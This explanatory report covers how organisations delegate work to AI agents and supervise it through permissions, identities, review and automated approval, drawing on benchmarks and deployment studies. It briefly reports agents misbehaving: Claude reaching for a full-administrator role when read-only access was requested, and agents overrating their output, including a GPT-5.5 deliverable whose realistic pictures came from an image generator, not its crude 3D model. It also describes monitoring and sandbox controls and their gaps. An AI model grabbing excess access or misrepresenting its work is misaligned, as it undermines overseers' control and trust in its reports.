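# How organisations supervise AI agents that do junior employees' work

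## What changes when an agent does a junior employee's work?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It can act on files, software or accounts, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. Organisations now give agents a good deal of work that used to go to junior staff, such as fixing code, processing invoices, drafting documents and answering customers. Supervising an agent means deciding what it may do, checking its work and deciding who is responsible for its mistakes. Firms have long had methods for supervising junior employees, but only some of those methods work for agents.

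Delegation means giving an agent a task and some authority to decide how to do it. Asking an agent to clear a backlog of unpaid invoices delegates far more than asking it to list them, because the agent then chooses which supplier to chase first and what to do about an invoice with no order number. A permission is something the agent is technically able and allowed to do, such as reading a folder, sending an email or issuing a refund. Review is a check of finished or partly finished work before anyone uses it. Accountability is a person's responsibility to explain mistakes in a piece of work, put them right and take the consequences.

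*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent in a mid-sized firm's finance department whose job description could almost be a junior clerk's. The agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the due date from each incoming invoice, matches the invoice to a purchase order and writes a short memo on anything odd, such as a price that does not match. It may send these documents to the right budget holder, ask for missing paperwork or schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run on its own, but it cannot release the money until a manager signs off.

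### What carries over from supervising a person

A new clerk usually starts on probation, with a low spending limit or no authority to spend, and a senior colleague checks and signs the work. The clerk learns from corrections and gets more freedom over time. Carelessness brings a warning, a bad appraisal or dismissal. These arrangements follow a pattern in which the manager sets goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the way during the work and assesses the result afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern to the management writer Peter Drucker.

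Of the controls used on junior employees, limited authority carries over best to agents. A clerk could break a rule that limits spending, but an organisation can enforce an agent's limit by withholding the permission to release money in the payment system. As long as somebody has set the permissions correctly, the agent can't release money even if it misreads an instruction.

Organisations can review and sign off an agent's work as they would a junior employee's, but there is much more of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior posts make up a shrinking share of technical hiring at the company, which develops the Claude models, and that by August 2026 agents in interactive use there were working six hours for every employee hour. Reading everything their agents produced would take even the non-technical staff half of their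 working week. Anthropic is about as far along in using agents as a company can be, so few other offices will see that ratio yet, though the technology already allows it. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, or helper agents. Copies of an agent also share a model and often share instructions, so ten copies are likely to make the same mistake at about the same time, whereas ten clerks who misunderstand a policy will probably misunderstand it in different ways.

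Probation works in part for agents too. A manager can start an agent on low-stakes invoices and widen its permissions as results come in, and a trial of one copy gives some evidence about all the others. But an agent's track record goes out of date sooner than a person's, because vendors replace the underlying model. Even if the new model is better, last quarter's record is for a different one. Fable 5.2, for example, scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects.

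The usual practice of starting a junior on short jobs and moving to longer ones may also mislead managers when an agent does the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that a model's success rate on the index did not fall as projects took humans longer. Models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Length is a better guide within a single field such as coding. In an office with many kinds of work, a manager cannot assume that an agent that handles the long jobs will also handle the short ones.

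Training an agent differs from training a clerk, who learns many things without being told, such as which supplier tends to bill twice. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent has no professional socialisation through which to learn such things and no tacit knowledge of the organisation, and that talking to it is not guaranteed to change how it behaves next time. Their example is a "secretary agent" that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. The correspondents include students, collaborators and journalists, and different confidentiality rules apply to them. A human secretary would learn on the job who may know what, but the head of the group has to write this down for the agent in advance, along with the conditions under which it must stop and hand over, and then read the logs and revise the instructions.

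Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and have not measured how much agents fail to pick up. They also claim only that these channels are unreliable, not that they are missing. A firm can store notes for an agent to read at the start of each task. Written instructions even have an advantage over coaching, because a correction reaches every copy of the agent at once.

Sanctions do not carry over to agents. Wiles and colleagues point out that an employer can reward, punish, train or reassign a person, but cannot hold an AI system accountable in that ordinary sense, whatever its job title (23% of the managers they surveyed said their organisation already lists agents on its organisational or workflow charts). A firm can switch an agent off or change vendor, but it cannot make the agent take more care over the next invoice by threatening to punish it. The pressure to get things right,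 which a clerk would partly bear, therefore falls entirely on people who did not do the work and may not have seen it.

### Two ideas from the economics of delegation

Economists use "agent" for anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, the "principal". *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) starts from the observation that such a person will not always act in the principal's best interests, and that ensuring they do is never free. It defines agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the subordinate spends on guarantees of good conduct (called bonding), and a residual loss, which is the harm from decisions that still differ from those that would have served the principal best. Monitoring here includes budget limits and operating rules as well as watching, so withholding permission to release payments counts. Bonding largely does not apply to an AI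 agent, which has nothing of its own to pledge, so the remaining costs are monitoring and the loss it fails to prevent.

In an invented example, the invoice agent prepares 400 packets a day, four of them wrong, and a manager needs three minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 20 hours. Checking 80 at random takes four hours and on average catches fewer than one of the four errors. The agency cost for the day is the manager's four hours plus the losses from the three or so undetected errors. More checking takes more of the manager's time but reduces those losses. The firm should stop where another hour of checking costs as much as it saves, which will normally leave some errors undetected.

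The second idea is the distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision (Aghion and Tirole, 1997, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*). In the meantime, the manager in the example has formal authority over all 400 payments, since none goes out without a signature. But the manager lacks real authority over the 320 payments whose packets nobody has examined, because the agent's recommendation determines whether they are approved.

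Aghion and Tirole do not put this down to laziness. In their model the superior learns the facts of a decision with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns them with probability *e*. If she knows the facts, she picks the option that is best for her, worth *B*. If only he knows them, she accepts his favourite option, which is worth on average a fraction α of *B* to her, because a blind choice of her own would be worse. Her expected payoff is

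*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her attention. Checking 80 packets out of 400 makes *E* equal to 0.2. Suppose that the agent always has the facts, so that *e* is 1, and that an unchecked packet is worth 99% of a checked one. The manager then gets 99.2% of the best possible result before counting her time, and the other 16 hours of checking would buy her the last 0.8%. Hardly anyone would spend them. If an unchecked packet is worth only 60% of a checked one, the same habits leave her with 68%, and the checking starts to look cheap. The trouble is that a manager who has stopped looking has little means of telling which of these situations she is in.

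In this model, a superior who is overloaded, has many subordinates or faces urgent decisions is less able to inform herself, so real authority shifts to her subordinates. A fast agent running in many copies can create all three conditions at once, even if the rule about who signs stays the same.

Both theories fit software imperfectly because they assume a subordinate with interests of his own, such as perks, a career or an easier life. Baum and colleagues would replace divergent interests with misalignment and behavioural drift. In their account, the agent is not pursuing interests of its own but may have dispositions that differ from what the principal wants. One of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for giving away formal authority is that a human subordinate puts more effort into finding good projects when the boss cannot overrule him. There is no obvious reason to expect that of an AI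 agent. The point about information still holds, because someone who has not looked at the file depends on the person or AI agent that has, regardless of motives.

### What people delegate now

Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork as a move from conversation towards delegation. The user sets a task, and Cowork plans it and carries it out. For example, it can turn screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, or scattered notes into the first draft of a report.

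Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorts 1.2 million sessions, held from 11 to 31 May 2026 at more than 600,000 organisations, into 20 kinds of work. The largest, at 33.4%, was business process and operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets, building onboarding checklists and pulling updates from several places into one report. Writing and content was next at 16.4%. Software development made up 8.7%, and customer support 0.8%.

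Much of this looks like work that a firm would give a junior employee, but the sample cannot show whether juniors used to do it. The labels describe only the task, so a director who has Cowork build a slide deck counts the same as a trainee who does. The sample also covers only one vendor's office product. Programmers mostly use a different product, Claude Code, so the low figure for software is weak evidence about agents in general. Finance and human resources have no categories of their own, which probably inflates the largest category. An automated system did the labelling, and about 5% of sessions were personal. Anthropic capped the number of sessions it sampled per hour, so the figures are shares and do not measure total use.

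How much people delegate also depends on the product. In data for its Economic Index, Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in ordinary chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session producing one contained a single human prompt. People supervise the work as they steer it through those 13 rounds, so someone who gives only one instruction has just the result to go on.

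### How capable the agents are

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures roughly what an employer would want to know about an agent's work. It uses 240 projects, most of them collected through freelance platforms, each with the client's brief, the input files and the version that a professional delivered. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis, and the median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the files, and three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority of the evaluators judge that the agent's version is at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

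In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026 with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 41.3%. Better models may not explain all of a rise like this. In a round of tests between those dates, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, but the Center for AI Safety had also given the agents better tools and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Not every office will get the top score either, since Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, and that model scored 21.3%.

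How well agents perform depends heavily on the kind of work. The index leaves out projects that involve dealing with clients or working in a team, which fill much of a junior's day, and it includes a lot of design and video work that most offices never need. The best agent on the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, none met the group's standard for an employee.

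If 41.3% of projects are acceptable, a client who accepted everything unread would get substandard work in nearly six projects out of ten, without knowing which ones. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output, so they are not much help in identifying the substandard projects. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, and the good-looking picture came from an image generator, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D file. An automated judge was also too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators passed 6.25%.

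Failures may also be getting harder to spot. In 2025, nearly 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. Anyone can catch such problems, but Fable 5's engagement ring design looked far better than earlier attempts, and only a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were not professional work.

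Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project representing hours of work. A manager may need longer, because the evaluators could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version, which a manager who has delegated the task doesn't have.

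## What have organisations that delegate such work reported?

Two studies give the broadest view of how organisations delegate work to agents and keep control of it. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economics team conducted 66 interviews at 58 American businesses that use its Claude models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers the people who build agents, drawing on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners. The two studies overlap less than one might expect, because Anthropic's interviewees talked a good deal about friction between people, while the agent builders talked about limits in the software.

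### What 58 companies told Anthropic

The businesses ranged from AI start-ups and hedge funds to law firms, trucking companies and century-old manufacturers. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose them for variety and do not present them as a representative sample. Anthropic groups what the interviewees described into automation driven by managers, experimentation started by employees, and reorganisation of jobs around AI.

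When management decides to have an agent do an expert's work, it usually needs that expert to write the instructions, design the workflow and judge the results. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that one employee compared helping with such a project to building their own coffin. Employees who expect the agent to replace them have little reason to write down the unusual cases that only they know about, and the agent will then handle those cases badly.

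One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules. Managers hoped that human reviewers would then get through twice as many documents, and *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that they cut planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. The gain in output has been harder to achieve. According to Huxiu, managers struggled to persuade staff to take on double the workload. Some reviewers can now finish a review in two minutes while others still need more than ten, and managers have considered gift cards to speed people up.

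The reviewers who took two minutes may have learned to use the agent's findings well or stopped checking. A gift card for speed would reward them equally in either case. Only comparing the errors that fast and slow reviewers let through would show which explanation is right.

Some firms also use AI to monitor their staff. Supervisors start the day with an AI-generated report on each employee's workload and error rate, and can immediately ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour. One engineering executive said that employees now have to make their work understandable to the boss's agent as well as to the boss.

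Bottom-up experimentation starts with employees automating parts of their own jobs. The researchers could classify about 100 pieces of AI-built software, and Faisal reports that 80% of these automated manual work, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration rates and learned from Claude that the language it was written in was called Python. Such an inspector can tell whether the filtration figures look plausible but cannot read the code to find out what happens when a sensor fails.

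Some companies decided against delegating because they had nobody to maintain or support the result. The operations director of a large law firm wanted to build a recruitment board with AI but dropped the idea because ready-made software cost $30 to $100 a month and the firm could not expect its recruiting manager to work as a software engineer too. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but it dropped the feature because it had no support staff who could serve customers in those languages.

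Other employees gave less thought to who would deal with the output. Interviewees spoke of "Claude grenades", long AI-generated texts that a heavy user sends to colleagues, in one case seven pages of instructions for the IT team. Huxiu reports that the sender may spend seconds on such a message and the recipient more than ten minutes working out what it means. This in effect leaves the review to someone who never agreed to do it. The recipient may also refuse, as one employee did by saying in a work group chat that they did not read AI emails. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions, a mistake that checking only the arithmetic would miss.

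Supervision is harder still when employees hide what they have automated. Two partners at a law firm asked a legal assistant how he got AI to write better letters than his colleagues', but he regarded the method as his private advantage and did not want to share it. An executive elsewhere found that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. They had sensible reasons for keeping quiet, since among the uses of AI whose results interviewees described, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, but only 7% directly benefited employees. But a firm can't limit the permissions of an automation it does not know about, and it may find out only when the person who maintained it leaves.

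The uses that interviewees rated most highly tended to come with larger changes to jobs. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every site each morning and write up progress for clients. An agent now does both, and the manager discusses the project's more important questions with clients. At a law firm, junior lawyers no longer need to draft certain documents from scratch. They review and revise the AI's drafts with senior lawyers instead, so that they still learn to tell a good document from a bad one.

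Neely describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. He objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries. An executive who does this work instead may also be the only person who sees the answer, and may not be able to tell whether the query was the right one.

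Some companies have merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester. One person can then take a product from start to finish, but the firm loses the separate tester's independent check on the developer and needs to replace it. Other companies have built shared data warehouses and secure hosting, where sales and operations staff can query business data and run the tools they make. This probably gives the firm more control than banning home-made software would, because the firm can set permissions in one place.

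The link between reorganisation and value depends on the interviewees' own ratings. A manager who has rebuilt a department around AI has reasons to rate the result highly, and firms may reorganise only where a trial has already succeeded. The contrast between top-down and bottom-up adoption also appears outside Anthropic's customer base, in MIT IPC's industry report *Humans in the Loop* (2026).

### How engineers limit the agents they build

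Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. Many of the 306 survey respondents were still developing their agents, so the main results come from 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents with such systems who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs, usually domain experts, operators or end users.

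The 74% represents 23 of 31 systems. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and this sample came from conferences, an online course and the researchers' professional networks. The paper says these teams depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, and 52% also used a model to judge outputs. Human evaluation also includes experts who help to test an agent before launch. The figure therefore does not mean that a person reads everything that three-quarters of deployed agents produce.

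The number of steps is also only a rough guide to risk, because an agent might take nine steps to read nine documents but only one to send the wrong document to a client.

In 16 of the 20 cases described in the interviews, developers had fixed the order of the work in advance and left the agent discretion only within each task. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works through each step on its own, but the sequence and objectives stay the same.

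Teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. An agent that helps software engineers sort through incidents can read the live system but cannot change it, so the worst it can produce is a misleading bug report. Another agent has the same access rights as the person using it. Several agents that can make changes do so in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the live system, and those changes must pass rule-based checks before they go further. Customer-facing agents tend to have especially tight limits, such as a fixed set of documents to search and required human approval at critical steps.

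According to Pan and colleagues, these restrictions explain how developers have put agents into production even though they rank reliability as their biggest challenge. Developers choose settings in which an unreliable agent can do little harm, and they often start with their own employees as users because an expert is close by when something goes wrong.

Interviewees said that they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and mostly relied on design choices such as read-only access to keep systems secure. Yet 69% of agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. Read-only access stops an agent from corrupting a record, but the agent can still show that record to the wrong person.

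Some teams divide the checking between people and a second model. The second model scores its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, nobody would find the wrong answers that the second model had scored highly. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human review.

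Teams tune instructions and tests to a particular model's behaviour, and some have found that switching to a newer one broke workflows that used to work. One team therefore kept older models running alongside the new ones. This is some evidence that an agent's track record goes out of date when its model is replaced.

### What has changed since 2025

The survey predates the current models. The interviewed teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3. One reason teams gave for limiting an agent's steps was that its plans could vary from one run to the next. That reason may be weaker now that models are better.

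Newer figures suggest that agents now run for longer, though none comes from repeating the survey's question. Anthropic found that, among its own engineers, the number of actions its programming agent Claude Code completed before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20 within six months. Of the businesses surveyed for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% deployed coding agents for production code and more than half ran agents through workflows with several steps. In Anthropic's usage data, people worked back and forth with Claude in just over half of conversations in its chat product. Automated use dominated among customers whose software calls the model directly, and these customers have to decide for themselves when to involve a person.

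The best recent evidence on checking comes from records of work rather than interviews. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million events from 718 firms, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the economists could compare changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet done so, which helps to separate the effect of AI from trends that affected all the firms.

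Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not increase as much. Review was the bottleneck when programmers used agents. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

More revisions could mean that agents write worse code, that their changes are harder to follow, or that reviewers trust them less. In any case, reviewers at these firms were still sending work back, so they had not started to approve everything unread. But comments and revisions reflect only the problems that reviewers noticed, so they don't measure how many reviewers missed.

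### How the arrangements compare

Anthropic's Claude Code team faces the same bottleneck, because agents write more and more of its code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team combines several layers of automated checks with AI review, and asks for human approval depending on how risky a change is. The team wants to spend less time on manual review without causing more incidents or breaking features that used to work. This depends heavily on how well the team sorts changes by risk, because a dangerous change that looks low-risk will get the lighter check.

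The other six deployments below are anonymous.

| Deployment | What the agent does and may touch | Who or what checks | What the firm or team reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code team | Contributes changes to the product's code | Automated checks and AI review, with human approval according to risk | Aims for less manual review without more regressions or incidents | InfoQ |
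| Insurance approval for clinicians | Handles medical records in a fixed sequence of tasks | A second model scores answers; experts see the low scores and a sample of the rest | Feedback arrives late, as financial losses or delayed approvals | Pan and colleagues |
| Incident triage for software engineers | Reads the live system through a restricted interface and writes bug reports | Engineers review the reports | The agent cannot modify the live system | Pan and colleagues |
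| Infrastructure maintenance | Explores freely, but only in a sandbox | Automated builds and tests | Fast automatic feedback lets the team improve the agent quickly | Pan and colleagues |
| Document approval | Checks documents against the company's rules | Human reviewers | Some reviews take two minutes, others more than ten | Huxiu |
| Legal drafting | Writes first drafts of certain documents | Junior and senior lawyers together | Juniors no longer draft these documents from scratch | Huxiu |
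| Construction progress reports | Collects updates from sites and compiles the daily report | Not stated | The project manager has more time for clients | Huxiu |

The agent with the most freedom does work that a machine can check. A compiler and a good set of tests will catch many of the faults in code, so a team can let an agent try things in a sandbox and discard the failures. Pan and colleagues found that such quick, automatic feedback was unusual. An insurer, for example, may take weeks to reject a badly prepared request, and by then the agent may have prepared many others in the same way. Where only an expert can recognise good work, it makes sense to have the agent draft or recommend and leave the final step to a person.

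The cases differ less by industry than one might expect. Whether the agent reads a live system or drafts a legal document, its output has no effect until a professional acts on it. The document-approval company is in a weaker position because its managers want to halve the time human review takes, and the value of that review depends on what reviewers do in that time.

These accounts are much clearer about who checks an agent's output than about who owns the agent, meaning the named person who answers inside the organisation for what it does. A lawyer who revises a draft takes responsibility for that document, but somebody also has to decide who may change the agent's instructions and when to switch it off. Pan and colleagues studied applications, technical methods, evaluation and deployment challenges, and ownership was not one of their research questions. Only 3% of the practitioners ranked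 governance as their top challenge, against 38% for technical performance. That may partly reflect who answered, since a compliance department would probably have ranked the challenges differently.

### How far to trust these accounts

Every company in *Working with AI* was a Claude customer at the time, so the sample excluded firms that had tried the product and given up on it. Neely calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census". The study is weak evidence of how often problems occur, but good evidence that they do, since Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to collect stories about Claude grenades and faulty forecasts.

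Companies also have reasons to describe themselves favourably. Outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study of its own staff, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The Guardian also noted that Anthropic might list on the stock market as soon as November. Investors like to hear that a company can grow without hiring, and ServiceNow's finance chief told them much the same in October. The figures may still be accurate, but companies with disappointing results have less reason to publish them.

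*Measuring Agents in Production* did not depend on one vendor's customers, and its interviewers had no ties to the organisations they studied. But it also has a selection problem, because it was designed to study teams behind successful systems. If a firm used the same step limits and human checks but still had to withdraw its agent, that agent would not be among the deployed systems, so the study can't show that these controls caused the success. Funding came partly from companies that sell AI products or advice, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Accenture, and some of the researchers worked at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

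Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings as qualitative evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They relied on what engineers told them, and describe direct audits of deployed systems as follow-up work. This reliance on self-reports matters particularly for supervision, because an engineer can accurately report that an expert must approve every action without knowing how carefully the expert reads when busy.

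The most serious gap is the lack of error rates. A manager deciding whether to copy one of these arrangements would want to know how many tasks the agent attempted, how many it got wrong, how many of those errors the check caught and how long the checking took. Commercial secrecy explains part of this gap, but many firms may not have the numbers. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 evaluated their agents without test tasks that had known answers. In the survey, only 39% compared their agent with a person or ordinary software doing the same job, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. Of those who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, which is unsurprising because the survey covered people who had gone on to deploy one.

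Without such numbers, claims about speed are hard to interpret. Practitioners told Pan and colleagues that agents that take minutes to complete a task are still ten times as fast as people. Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes for a task and an agent needs six. If a colleague spends 20 minutes checking each result, and one result in five is so poor that the clerk has to start again, the task takes an average of 32 minutes of staff time (20 for the check, plus a fifth of 60). The agent is ten times as fast as the clerk, but the firm saves a little less than half of the labour. If the colleague checks for only five minutes, the apparent saving rises to more than 70%, but the colleague will probably miss some of the poor results.

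## What may an agent do without asking?

Limits on what an agent can do reduce this checking, because nobody has to look for mistakes the agent could not have made. To set these limits, an organisation has to decide whose login the agent uses, what that login can access, and who or what allows an action when the agent attempts it.

Organisations can enforce such limits because an agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this software a harness. The model generates text proposing an action, and the harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model. When an action needs approval, the harness pauses before carrying it out. An agent's autonomy, the degree to which it can decide on and carry out actions independently, therefore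 depends on how people configure the harness as well as on how good the model is.

### Whose login does the agent use?

Business software grants access by account, so an agent needs one. The quickest solution is to let it use an employee's. The agent then has all the employee's permissions, including those its task doesn't require, and the system logs its actions under the employee's name. If a finance manager lends a login to an invoice agent and the agent sends a wrong payment, the system will record that the manager released it.

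A service account belongs to software rather than a person. Several programs often share one, so it needs enough access for all of them. The log then shows that some program changed a record, but not which one. Closing the account to stop a misbehaving agent also stops every other program that uses it.

An organisation can avoid both problems by giving the agent its own identity. It can then match the agent's access to its job, find its actions in the log and switch off that agent alone. The organisation still has to choose the permissions well, because an agent with an administrator's access can do a great deal of damage even if its actions are easy to trace.

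Many organisations use a mixture of identities for their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports on a survey in which 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36% gave an agent its own identity and 12% were unsure what identity their agents used. As one would expect from this mixture, 68% of the organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

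Nearly three-quarters of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey agreed that agents often get more access than they need. This figure reflects respondents' impressions rather than an audit, and the survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells software for controlling such access. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), distributed by the identity company Strata, only 28% of respondents could trace an agent's actions back to a human sponsor in all their systems.

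Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* explains how the company gives agents separate identities. An organisation starts with a blueprint, a template that sets the base permissions for a type of agent. Each agent made from the blueprint gets its own ID. It can also have a user account in the staff directory, with a mailbox and a place in the organisation chart, but no password that somebody could share. Administrators can set permissions on the blueprint, the individual agent and its user account. According to Microsoft, disabling the blueprint instantly shuts down every agent made from it. This helps when all the agents are making the same mistake.

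An agent in Agent 365 can also act on behalf of a user, with that user's permissions. Microsoft recommends this when the agent needs the user's email or files, and a separate identity for the agent when it does scheduled tasks or background work. An invoice agent should normally have its own identity, because acting on behalf of a manager could give it the manager's right to release payments.

OpenAI makes a similar promise for Frontier, its platform for building and running agents in large companies. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the platform in February, it said each agent would have its own identity with explicit permissions, but gave little detail about how customers would set those permissions.

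There is no settled standard yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access in a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026; see also Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST was still presenting its next steps in November.

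### What can that login reach?

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. It is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software because an agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list them all in advance. Organisations may be tempted to grant broad access so that the agent never gets stuck. Agents can also seek more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt.

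OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates what its coding agent, Codex, can technically do from when it must ask. A sandbox sets the technical limit. By default, Codex can read and edit files and run commands in the project folder, but it has no network access. It must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. In the cloud version, passwords and other secrets are available while the system prepares the workspace, but the system removes them before the agent starts, so the agent cannot leak them.

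*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Codex settings for OpenAI's own staff. Codex can visit approved websites without asking, needs approval for unfamiliar ones and cannot visit blocked ones. Users cannot override administrators' requirements. The logs include the user's original request and each approval decision, so security staff can compare what the user asked for with what the agent did.

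An organisation can try out an agent in a test environment before giving it access to live systems. A finance department could run an invoice agent on copies of last year's invoices and compare its decisions with those its clerks made. Mistakes there do no harm, as long as the agent's test login does not also work on the live system.

Spending caps need to cover the total as well as each transaction. An agent that may spend up to $500 at a time could do so a thousand times in an afternoon. A daily cap limits the loss even when nobody is watching.

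An agent should always ask a person before taking some actions, especially irreversible ones. Codex always asks before using a connected app's tool that is labelled "destructive", but this only helps if the tool's developer has labelled it correctly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, asking about every irreversible action would produce about eight requests per 1,000 actions.

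Few offices should expect a figure this low. Claude classified each action individually, and nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where people can often undo a change. An agent that writes to suppliers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Some reversible actions also do harm. For example, a payment clerk can correct a wrong entry, but the supplier may already have stopped deliveries.

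### Who decides at the moment of action?

Once an agent has a permission, the organisation can still control when the agent uses it. The organisation can have a person approve each request, write rules that settle common cases in advance, or let a second model decide.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In principle this gives the user the most control, but the number of requests makes it hard to take each one seriously. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of them. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading them.

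Written rules are consistent and take up no one's attention. OpenAI's own rules, for example, let Codex view proposed code changes without approval, but can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that an organisation can distribute a set of rules to all its developers so that they don't each have to write their own. People who write their own rules often make them too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed a whole programming language, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything.

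A second model can judge actions that no rule covers. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. An organisation can still add rules that always block an action or always require a person's approval.

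Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, but its second model reviews only requests that would otherwise go to a person. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. The reviewing model can allow low-risk and medium-risk requests, can allow high-risk ones only if the user has authorised them clearly enough, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action does not go ahead.

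OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewing model approves around 99% of the requests it receives. That is higher than the human approval rate for Claude Code, though the requests differ. These figures don't measure whether the refusals were right. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, so that safe work no longer needs approval, rather than train the reviewer to approve it.

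Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, partly because testers in its own experiment had approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It is now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except at organisations with special settings for health data. Administrators can turn it off, but at a firm that has never discussed who should approve an agent's actions, a model may already be approving them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

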